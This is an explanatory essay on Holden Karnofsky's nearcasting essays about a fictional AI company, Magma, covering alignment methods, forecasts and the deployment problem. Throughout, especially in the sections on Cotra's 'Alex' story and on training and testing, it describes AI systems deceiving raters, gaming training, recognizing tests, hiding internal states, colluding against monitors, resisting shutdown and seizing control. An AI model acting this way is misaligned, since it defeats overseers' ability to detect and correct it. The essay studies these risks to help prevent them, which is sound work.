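# Holden Karnofsky's nearcasting and the AI deployment problem

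## What is nearcasting, and what situation did Karnofsky imagine?

Nearcasting is a method of answering strategic questions about very powerful AI, such as how to make it safe and when to release it, by assuming that it will arrive soon in a world otherwise much like today's. Holden Karnofsky introduced the method in August 2022 and used it in a series of essays that ran into 2023. The series centers on an imaginary company, Magma, which is about a year away from such AI and has a limited lead over its competitors.

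Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was its co-CEO when he wrote the essays. According to 80,000 Hours, he oversaw billions of dollars in grants there for AI safety, pandemic control and farm animal welfare. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*.

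### Caution and competition

Karnofsky's subject is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His main example is PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", in which AI systems can do all the human work that advances science and technology. In his 2021 essay *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Although he held these beliefs and had a large budget, he mostly didn't know what to spend it on.

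Karnofsky describes two sensible ways of looking at the problem, which recommend opposite actions. In what he calls the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building PASTA in haste. The worst of these is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scramble in which rival coalitions that already have the technology try to outrun or attack one another is nearly as bad. Someone who thinks this way will want to build trust between the major powers and discourage heavy investment in AI research. The "competition" frame focuses on who builds PASTA first, so a funder might sensibly speed up a laboratory with wise leaders, or AI development in less authoritarian countries. Even a grant already made can be hard to judge. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the interviewer raised the question of whether Karnofsky regretted Open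 Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously, but he worried that people would overrate competition, because helping the good guys win is more stirring than helping everybody avoid an accident, and because hurrying tends to be rewarded. Which frame matters more depends on how hard it is to align AI with its developers' intentions. If it is very hard, rushing raises the chance of the worst outcome, whereas if it is easy, whoever builds the AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, so it matters a great deal who they are. Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In an informal survey he cites, which was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

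### Asking about a nearer world

These questions are hard partly because they concern a technology that may be decades off, in a world nobody can describe. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed to assume a particular world and work out what follows. He modeled this on the "now-cast" of the election site FiveThirtyEight, which projected who would win if the vote took place today, an easier question than who will win on election day. He thought it was a bit of a stretch to imagine transformative AI arriving today, so he settled for a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". In a later essay he compared the method to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

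*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a survey of ten approaches to AI strategy, turns nearcasting into a procedure. The analyst first describes a near future in which someone could develop powerful AI. The analyst then asks what goals to pursue in that future, what the important actors could do, and which facts make those actions possible. For example, a company may need a certain capability, or all the leading companies may need to believe in the risk. Finally, the analyst asks how the real world is likely to differ from the imagined one, and whether the differences change the goals or the available actions.

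Karnofsky makes a modest case for nearcasting and labels all of it speculative. A nearcast gives a starting point for thinking about other scenarios. It also directs attention to the scenarios in which thinking ahead is most valuable. If transformative AI comes especially soon, the nearcast's assumptions are especially likely to hold, there will be little time to think once events begin, and few other people will have prepared. This argument does not require early arrival to be likely, and by his 2021 estimates it wasn't. Finally, people can repeat the exercise every few years and see how the advice changes. He would not call this a good feedback loop, but he considers it better than most of what the field has.

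That seems generous. An election forecaster finds out on election night whether he was right, but someone who repeats a nearcast learns how his advice has changed as the world changed, not whether the old advice would have worked, because the event it was for did not happen. One reader of the essay objected that the name makes nearcasting sound as credible as nowcasting, which has a track record and decent feedback, when nearcasting has neither. He suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. Scenario planning is a fair description of what Karnofsky does, though whether this particular piece of scenario planning is any good is a separate question.

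Karnofsky's more basic reservation is that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge rests on observation and experiment. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. He replies that the evidence against futurists is weaker than people suppose, partly because past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, and that trying to be reasonable about a neglected question has often worked well. A nearcaster has to tell the robust features of a scenario from the accidental ones, much as one can predict that the planet will warm over several decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

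The essays came out in this order, with two forerunners:

- September 2021: *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on caution and competition.
- July 2022: Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, introduces Magma.
- August 2022: *AI strategy nearcasting*, on the method and the scenario, followed within days by *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*
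- September 2022: *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*.
- December 2022: *Racing through a minefield*, which treats deployment for general readers.
- February 2023: *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*.
- March 2023: *Success without dignity*, a story in which things go tolerably well.

### Magma's position

Karnofsky borrowed the fictional company Magma from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, along with many of her assumptions. Magma's leaders have good reason to believe they can develop something like PASTA within about a year, and they have not already done so by accident. They would build it using human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Put crudely, people give the AI a thumbs up when they approve of what it did and a thumbs down when they don't, over a very wide range of tasks, until it is good at earning a thumbs up.

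Magma can also delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. This may be because it has more money, better algorithms or better people, or because its closest rivals are just as careful.

Otherwise, the world is roughly as it was in 2022. AI still learns by trial and error, and its developers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it hasn't caused "explosive" growth, which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. AI also can't yet give anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else.

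### Why Magma cannot simply go ahead

The reason comes from Cotra's essay, in which she argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if HFDT keeps working as they scale it up to models that do frontier science on their own, and if the companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

In Cotra's story, Magma trains a single model, Alex, which becomes good at long-range planning and gains a detailed understanding of its own situation, including how its training works and what sort of people give the rewards. Those people make mistakes, so they will sometimes give the highest rating to a deceptive answer, one that flatters them or makes a result look better than it is. Alex can recognize these cases, and its training pushes it to exploit them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Alex looks safe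 in every test because looking safe is rewarded, so Magma learns much less from good test results than it would like.

As long as Magma can switch Alex off or restore an earlier version, the damage is limited. But after release, many copies of Alex advance technology faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. At some point, taking control becomes a better strategy for Alex than mostly doing what people want while manipulating them a little. The argument applies whether Alex wants reward, in which case it can seize the means of rewarding itself indefinitely, or something else, which it would have more freedom and resources to pursue. If people catch and penalize an early attempt, they may only teach Alex to be more patient.

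Cotra's argument is conditional. She assumed racing and minimal precautions as a baseline, without predicting either. She reports that some machine-learning researchers thought her scenario more likely than she did but the danger much smaller. They seem to disagree with her about what training on approval produces. Cotra claims that honesty and obedience never quite earn the highest possible reward, so strong enough training will select for something else. A critic can grant that raters make mistakes and still doubt that the resulting training pressure produces a model that schemes, rather than a mostly honest one with some bad habits.

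Magma faces a risk whether it releases its AI or waits. Karnofsky calls the danger that Magma's own AI causes a catastrophe "action risk", and the danger that Magma holds back and a less careful developer's AI causes one "inaction risk". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Magma's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released today and a 10% chance after a year of safety work, while a careless rival's would have a 40% chance. If no rival can release a system within the year, waiting halves the risk. If one might, waiting lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival releases first is below one in three. (At one in three, the risk from waiting is ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%, the same as releasing today.) Much in the scenario therefore depends on Magma's lead of 6 to 24 months, which keeps that chance close to zero for a while.

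Magma is therefore in crunch time, a short period just before transformative AI when decisions and safety work matter unusually much. Its researchers can finally study something close to the system that worries them, and they have at most a year or two to do it. Karnofsky does not use the phrase when he sets out the scenario, but Stein-Perlman lists it as a related concept right after discussing nearcasting, when he asks which possible worlds deserve the most effort. In Robert Wiblin's interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, the phrase means the period in which AI improves itself. AI companies say they will then use their AI's labor for alignment and security, but Wiblin notes that none has committed to a specific share of that labor.

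### Is it near, and could anyone know?

Karnofsky himself points out the weakest part of the scenario. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's, then the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, must be very fast. He expected a takeoff that was quick by most people's standards, but not that quick. Cotra says the same of her story. She mainly expects companies to train and release models continuously for years, with no clear line between development and deployment. Both kept the fast version because a single large decision is easier to think about than dozens of small ones, and because the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely it is to come this way.

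In 2022 Karnofsky merely stipulated that such AI was "knowably near". By November 2026 some well-informed people thought this was roughly true. The evaluator METR tracks AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do less well at work without checkable answers, and PASTA would need to be good at such work. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of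 the results useful.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with most of the gain probably due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had not expected this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-times speed-up from AI that they now infer.

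In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. This is narrower than PASTA because it covers only AI research. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second forecast is closer to PASTA and best fits Magma's situation, and it amounts to about even odds within fourteen months.

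Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single source of evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. On the time horizons, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark results as a measure of useful research, but a weaker objection to the Anthropic estimate, for which METR also had internal data. Mowshowitz (2026),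 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but also reports many skeptics.

"Knowably" is still too strong a word, because forecasters who changed their minds this much in three months could change them back. Karnofsky asked only that Magma's own leaders have good reason for their belief, and AI companies do now seem to hold the best evidence. But METR says that Anthropic's researchers are also significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

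If AI has already doubled the pace of research at one company, the transition has begun before anyone has PASTA. That is closer to Cotra's main picture of takeoff than to her story about Alex. The rest of the transition may still be fast, but a real Magma would probably face its decision many times, each time about a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last one it released.

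## How could the leading company make its AI safe in the time it has?

Magma has 6 to 24 months, a system that could soon do most scientific work, and no reliable way to tell whether that system is safe. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) considered what the company could do in that time. He drew heavily on conversations with Cotra and the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, and expressed reservations about nearly every method. Magma needs AI that is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe but capable enough to help with the company's problems, including research on how to align still more capable AI. He declined to quantify "very unlikely" because people disagree so much about the default odds of catastrophe and about what odds would be acceptable.

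### Four properties and their imitations

The most ambitious property Magma could aim for is value-alignment, which means that the AI pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it was reasoning. It is unclear how to reward this, because people don't know what they would want if they understood much more. Training on human feedback also seems more likely to teach an AI to do whatever earns approval than to pursue those objectives.

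Karnofsky adds three properties that might be easier to achieve. Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. An honest AI would be useful even if it didn't share anyone's values, because Magma could ask whether its plan would leave a given person safe, informed and free from manipulation. But nobody knows how to compare an AI's answer with what the AI "knows", so trainers may reward answers that merely look honest to the best available judges. Corrigibility means letting people alter the AI or shut it down. An AI that gives way only while resistance would fail behaves the same in training as a corrigible one.

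Legibility means helping people understand the AI's reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best on the market. An illegible system might hand over opaque software and a list of factory instructions, with no justification except that its past instructions have worked. A legible one would teach engineers enough to design the panel themselves. Rewarding the AI for working panels gives it no reason to explain anything, but rewarding it for explanations may produce ones that convince people without being true.

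Karnofsky saw no clear, robust way to train an AI to have any of the four properties. He thought Magma should still train for all of them, at least as far as its best supervisors can judge, and then work on the problem that an AI could look safe to them without being safe.

### Training and testing

Part of this work is accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding only behavior that deserves it. Suppose the AI writes a program that corrupts the development environment to make its test scores look better. If the supervisors miss this and approve the program, they teach the AI to look for things they will miss. Magma can break the code into pieces small enough to check, have a second AI argue against the first, or spend far more time on each judgment. But even perfect rewards would not settle how the AI behaves in situations that never came up in training.

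Making the AI robust in unfamiliar situations is therefore a separate task. After release, it may have chances to take control that it never had before. Magma can't create those chances in training, so it has to simulate them. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and penalize that behavior. In an extreme case, they might let an AI take complete control of its own reward signal for a while, then train it not to. If this works, the AI either develops a reliable habit of avoiding such behavior or comes to assume that every apparent opportunity is a trap.

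Karnofsky imagines five rounds of this. In the first, Magma finds bad behavior in about the worst 1% of cases that arise in training and trains it away. In the second, it does the same for the worst 1% of those cases, and so on. After five rounds, it has dealt with the worst 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ of behavior, which would turn up about once in ten billion cases if training went on long enough.

Karnofsky warns against reading this figure as a one-in-ten-billion chance of disaster, because it is a share of the situations in training, and release brings new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one situation in a million after release gives the system a real chance to seize power, of a kind no test has reproduced, and that the system takes 1% of those chances. It would then try to seize power in 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ of situations, a hundred times the figure from training, and a widely used system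 could quickly encounter a hundred million situations. More rounds of the same training wouldn't help.

Christiano's idea of relaxed adversarial training might help. Researchers would find a way to describe or simulate for the model an input that they can't produce. For example, Karnofsky imagines trying to learn how a language model would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022. If methods of this kind were very advanced, he would not fear that an AI could tell training from reality unless it were vastly superintelligent.

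Magma must also prevent exploits by closing the holes in its software and among its staff that a misaligned system could use. For example, instead of telling a very capable AI to do everything needed to develop and manufacture some technology, Magma might ask it for a readable guide, which people and other AI systems then evaluate. Preventing exploits limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. It also makes misalignment less likely, because an AI that never finds a profitable exploit in training never earns a reward for using one.

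Finally, Magma has to test whether any of these measures are working. An audit might spend a hundred times the usual effort checking code that the normal process has passed as safe. If the audit turns up deception, Karnofsky thinks Magma should probably conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just penalize the deception and move on. Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Charlotte Siegmann draw a further consequence in a response to the essay. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system and a rival has a 4% chance. Magma is the better choice before testing, but good tests will more often than not show that its system is misaligned (a perfect test would do so 90% of the time), and Magma should then prefer to let the rival try.

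Another of Karnofsky's tests is meant to get a misaligned system to reveal itself. Magma puts an AI into a virtual environment where, if training has gone as intended, it will help some less sophisticated AIs. The AI could instead seize control of the whole environment, though Magma believes it isn't capable enough to escape into the real world. Magma commits to spending $10 million on running the environment and then shutting it and the AI down, whatever the AI does. Unlike in adversarial training, the AI isn't penalized for a takeover and keeps what it seizes until the money runs out.

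An AI that wants control therefore has a reason to take it now. It could instead behave well, hoping that Magma will then trust a later system that takes over the real world and rewards the earlier AI. If V is the value of the environment to the AI, W the value of the reward and q the chance of getting it, the AI should take control now when V > qW. But if W is a million times V, the AI does better to wait whenever q is above one in a million. An AI that wants to control things itself may also gain little from a later system's takeover, whereas one that wants the world to be a certain way may accept shutdown to help bring that about.

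Karnofsky argues by analogy that if people were on the way to building a utopia and learned that they were in a simulation, they would probably build it anyway rather than hold back to trick the programmers into releasing something like them. Lifland isn't convinced, at least for very advanced AI. If the claim is that revealing one's aims in this way is rational, he wants to see the expected-value calculation. If it is that people would do it irrationally, he sees no reason to expect AI to be irrational in the same way. Magma therefore learns a lot from the test if the AI takes over the environment, but much less if it doesn't.

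### How good results can mislead

All of this would be easier if Magma could read a model's internal state instead of inferring its aims from its behavior. Researchers could do very little of this in 2022. Karnofsky thought the method might be more useful for testing than for training. If Magma rewards internal states that look honest, it may teach the AI to disguise dishonest ones, whereas an AI that has never been penalized for its internal states has probably had no reason to disguise them. Lifland and Siegmann suggest using one tool in training and holding back another, as different as possible, to check whether the AI has learned to fool the first.

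Penalizing bad behavior can teach the same kind of disguise, as Karnofsky illustrates with a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. AI systems in the story fake data and steal money, their developers train them not to, and incidents become rarer. One character points to a chart on which incidents fall as models grow more powerful, and projects that a big enough model will essentially never have one. Another replies that the models may just be getting better at avoiding detection, which would produce the same chart. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his doping so well. He names a related problem after King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave them his kingdom. An AI that behaves well under human control may not do so once it has power.

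This second problem gets worse if models can recognize a test. Adversarial training is partly meant to make models suspect they are being tested, and a model that was just as suspicious in ordinary use would have a reason to behave well there too. The risk comes from suspicion dropping outside tests, and it grows with the size of the drop. Developers can also monitor their models at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes down to plan them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent misbehaving, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

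### Limited systems and systems that check one another

Magma may not need its most capable AI for everything. It could train systems that have little information about their own situation and work only on narrow problems, or systems that optimize only for immediate results. It could also reward a system for producing a plan that makes sense to people, regardless of how well the plan works. Such a "process-based" system has less incentive to tamper with the world, because tampering wouldn't change its reward. Lifland doubts that this would stay both safe and useful as AI advances. Supervisors can approve a bad plan if it is cleverer than anything they could devise, and a lot of thinking is hard to break into steps that someone can check. For example, he doubts that any arrangement of a million chess players rated 1500 could beat one player rated 2800.

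Karnofsky puts more weight on checks and balances, with a variety of AI systems supervising one another. They can flag deception, search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and look for security holes, so the effort going into alignment grows with the capabilities of the systems being supervised. A checker only has to spot the opportunities for deception that another AI can see and people can't, so it doesn't need to be better than people at everything.

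But if one system accuses another of lying, people must decide which to believe, and the more persuasive argument may not be the true one. The systems might also collude, giving up reward now to keep people deceived because they expect some benefit later. Karnofsky considers it a major open question whether collusion would make the whole approach fail. His main remedy is to use systems with different abilities, information and incentives, which should find it harder to coordinate. Either problem might appear only once AI can do many things that people can't follow.

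Karnofsky argues that the checks don't have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the odds of catching deception could make it much less rewarding. Lifland and Siegmann reply that this demands a lot from the supervisors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approved work earns 1 point, doing nothing earns 0, and supervisors catch 5% of deceptions. The penalty must exceed 19 points to make deception worse than doing nothing, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. If Magma sets it at 20 and the supervisors also mistake 5% of honest work for deception, honest work earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 points, so the AI does best by doing nothing. False alarms therefore have to be very rare. Magma also needs to know roughly how much deception it misses, because if it believed it caught half, it would set the penalty far too low. All of this assumes that the AI cares about the reward.

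### What would decide the outcome

Some possibilities would make most of these details irrelevant. If AI doesn't naturally learn to play the training game, ordinary trial and error will work and the outlook is good almost regardless of what else happens. Karnofsky thought this unlikely, though he knew people who disagreed. If AI becomes far more capable than its supervisors, the outlook is very bad, because it could deceive its judges, recognize every test and disguise its internal state. He suspected that many of the most confident pessimists have this second case in mind, often because they expect a sudden jump in capability. Many optimists imagine people using slightly superhuman systems to align slightly better ones. Karnofsky knew no answer to their argument that, even after a sudden breakthrough, a company could run its new algorithm on less computing power to get a system only slightly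 more capable than the ones it already trusts.

Karnofsky expected the real situation to fall somewhere between these cases, where a lot depends on whether the checks work and on how cautious Magma and other companies are. Caution takes time, and extra AI labor can't always shorten it. AI may find and patch particular security holes quickly, but developing a secure operating system could take much longer. An incautious company might train away each bad behavior as it appears and spend little on security because it thinks its systems aren't dangerous yet. One of those systems could then escape and leave back doors for more advanced systems to use.

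Karnofsky had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. Because there were few leading companies, he saw a solid hope that all of them would accept long delays, but a single careless one might be enough to ruin things. The range is wide, but some respondents to a survey he had cited a year earlier fell outside it, at both ends, though the survey asked a somewhat different question.

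### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the trouble starts well before AI surpasses the people supervising it. Karnofsky wrote up their long debate about this in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). They considered a training method that Karnofsky chose because it was simple and relatively safe. A company would train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, then use around ten more training episodes to make it imitate one alignment researcher, Alice. Both agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, but Soares is about 85% confident that the real result would be either dangerous or useless.

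He reasons that valuable research has to continue after the existing plan runs out. When that happens, Alice relies on habits that help with almost any goal, such as keeping her options open, removing obstacles and asking what she is really trying to achieve. An AI needs these habits to do the research, but they also give it most of what it needs to seek power. To be safe, it also needs Alice's decency, which is harder to learn from examples. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but a patient villain in her position wouldn't either, because it would be a bad plan. The AI can therefore predict what she does without learning whether she is decent or a patient villain. When it moves beyond its training, it tends to correct mistakes in how it pursues goals, because it notices that it isn't making progress, but nothing similar corrects mistakes in its restraint.

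Karnofsky replies that the AI would only need to avoid egregiously awful actions, not share all of Alice's values, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough for that. He also doubts that alignment research takes so much reflection, and can imagine a system that is "dumb in many ways" doing it very well. He thought that machine-learning researchers he had talked to, including Christiano, understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, although he was far from sure of this. Still, he came away thinking that alignment could turn out to be very hard for Soares's reasons, even with benign-looking training. One reader of the dialogue objected that Karnofsky seems to be relying on the imitation being good enough to be useful but not good enough to be dangerous, and that there may be no level between the two.

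Neither Karnofsky nor Soares has much evidence for his view. Soares says his confidence comes from imagining training runs, which is hard for anyone else to check. Karnofsky proposed some future observations that should change their views. Soares should become less confident if fairly ordinary models produce alignment research that seriously addresses the problem, and no disaster follows. Karnofsky should move toward Soares's view if AI is often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* while nothing comparable appears in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thinks a lot of the alignment work that encourages other people is obviously hopeless.

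### Magma's odds, and how far effort moves them

Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Siegmann gave it 56%. They thought a few months of full-time work on the question could move their estimates anywhere within 10–50% and 42–78%, respectively. Lifland reached his figure by adding 10% for unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% each for progress on the theory of agents, for a makeshift method such as debate working, and for reading a model's internals well enough to redirect its aims. Siegmann starts with a 10–60% chance that AI will do what its developers intend without months of special effort. If it doesn't, she gives Magma a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem with useful AI assistants, and 10% without them.

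Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much the chance of success would fall if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They used the answer as a guide to what doubling the effort would do. Lifland estimated a 3% fall and Siegmann 0.4%. Both figures are relative to the chance of success, so the absolute changes are smaller. Lifland put that chance at 25%, so losing 3% of it would raise the risk from 75% to 75.75%. Siegmann's estimate implies a rise of about 0.2 percentage points.

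This fits poorly with the idea of crunch time. If safety work matters unusually much then, losing half of it should make more difference than that. One reply is that the stakes are enormous, since 0.75 percentage points would amount to 60 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive. That is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone has much control over the outcome. Lifland explains his low figure by saying that success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody can change. He raised the figure somewhat while writing, because he came to think that a lot of effort during crunch time could affect how well people use AI to align more powerful AI.

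A better reply is that the number of people is the wrong thing to measure. Karnofsky claims that taking the risk more seriously is likely to reduce it, and much of what he recommends is up to Magma's leaders. They decide whether to delay a release, pay for an audit at a hundred times the normal cost, or treat a bad result as a reason to stop. Lifland's estimate of 25% is for a fairly cautious Magma with at least six months to spare, and he says he might be significantly more pessimistic without those assumptions. If that is right, the few people who run the leading companies may have a lot of influence over the outcome during this period, while one more safety researcher may have rather little.

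## When should powerful AI be deployed, and how can less careful developers be contained?

Even if Magma makes its own AI safe, other companies and governments may be close to building powerful AI with less care. The deployment problem, as Karnofsky calls it, is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while uncertain how safe it is and how close others are to building it. He compares this to a race through a minefield, where each runner wants to be ahead but anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger them all.

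Karnofsky divides the companies and governments racing to develop powerful AI into cautious actors, which take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, which don't. He hopes the cautious actors will always have enough combined power to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. He therefore doesn't want cautious developers to simply give up, because the incautious ones would then probably end up with the most powerful systems.

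Karnofsky's September 2022 deployment analysis gives Magma a partner called IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. Karnofsky mostly imagines its power as informal, with governments following its recommendations by default because it employs excellent people. He assumes that Magma and IAIA both have good intentions and act on them well, and that they see each other that way. He admits that this is rosy. If they distrusted each other, Magma might keep to measures that don't need IAIA's help, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary.

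The analysis has three phases with fuzzy boundaries. Karnofsky expects a series of alignment problems for systems with different capabilities, so he avoids saying that the next phase starts when someone "solves" alignment.

### Before anyone has safe transformative AI

In the first phase, Magma puts most of its effort into alignment. It also needs security that can keep hackers out and contain its own unfinished systems. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, more or less has the model, and may be much less careful with it than Magma. Stopping a state's hackers could take far more security than a company would normally pay for.

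Magma also has to decide what information to share and with whom. It should widely share safety techniques and evidence of danger, such as a demonstration of an AI manipulating its supervisors. It should be more careful with information about what its best systems can do, which might push incautious developers to race harder. These categories overlap, because a convincing demonstration that an AI is dangerous often also shows how capable it is. Karnofsky would sometimes share such information only with cautious competitors, but he doesn't say how to decide who counts as cautious.

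Magma can reduce the pressure to race by merging with competitors or giving them shares in itself, so that they gain if it wins. Such deals should get easier once it is clear who is ahead, though they would have to comply with antitrust law.

Meanwhile, IAIA tries to learn how close every major project is to dangerous AI and what safety tests it runs. It can criticize careless companies in public, or endorse careful ones, which helps them recruit staff and perhaps get computing power. If it has legal authority, it can penalize companies or shut them down. It can also broker unusual bargains. For example, AI chips might let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off, and rivals could agree to give each other this access.

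Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce much of this. He worries that companies racing to sell products will build AI that is safe enough to sell but ultimately catastrophic. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a general version of this worry, the "dangerous valley problem". A developer doesn't bear all the harm its AI might do, so making the AI safer can lead the developer to release a system that society would be better off without.

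Some made-up figures show how wide the valley can be. Say a company would earn $10 billion from a release and lose $100 billion, everything it has, in a catastrophe. The world would gain $50 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in the catastrophe. The company expects to gain from the release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but the world expects to gain only if it is below 0.5%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% would therefore lead the company to release, at an expected net loss to the world of $450 billion. An agency that only encouraged safety work could make things worse for a while, so IAIA also needs some way to stop a release.

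### Once one company has it

The second phase begins when Magma can be confident that some of its AI is transformative and safe. In principle, a company should deploy when waiting is riskier than deploying. Karnofsky doesn't quantify this because both risks are hard to assess. But once AI is safe enough, he wants cautious developers to deploy it urgently as a defense against other people's AI.

Magma can use its AI to align the next, more capable system, find and patch security holes, and search its data for signs of misaligned AI. Even its ordinary products help, because they make it harder for misaligned AI or careless companies to earn money. IAIA can now demand more, and might require every system above a certain capability to do as well in safety tests as one aligned with the best known methods. Countries that refuse inspections might lose access to Magma's best products.

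Karnofsky hopes that this advantage will grow. Safe systems should attract more users and money, which would fund research that keeps them ahead. But alignment methods may stop working as AI advances, or dangerous developers may invest more. A small amount of dangerous AI might do catastrophic damage even if most AI is safe, and people may misuse aligned AI. Magma could train its systems to refuse dangerous requests, but a conversation with an AI researcher left Karnofsky with the impression that others could easily train the refusals away.

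Karnofsky would be nervous even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because many developers might still try to build AI without the extra effort. If ten developers each independently skipped it with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To reduce this to 10%, each developer's chance of skipping it would have to fall to about 1%.

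How bad that is depends on how much damage one careless developer can do when the other nine also have powerful AI. The risk of catastrophe is up to 65% if one careless developer is enough to cause it, but about 0.16% if it takes at least five of the ten to overwhelm the others. Much of the disagreement about containment is therefore about whether attack is easier than defense.

### Force, and how rivals might respond

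If nothing else can prevent the release of dangerous AI, Karnofsky thinks governments may have to suppress it by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. IAIA would recommend this, or order it if it had the authority. He cites as precedents the suppression of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in June 2023, he argued that enforcement doesn't have to wait for a treaty, because the United States has imposed its wishes on other countries through soft power, threats and cyberwarfare. He worries that governments may respond to a warning about dangerous AI by deploying the most advanced AI they can before their rivals do, unless the warning comes from people they already trust.

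Magma and IAIA might support releasing AI that could cause a catastrophe, as "a true last resort", if others are about to release something worse. Karnofsky wants a high bar for this, since anyone making the decision may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first.

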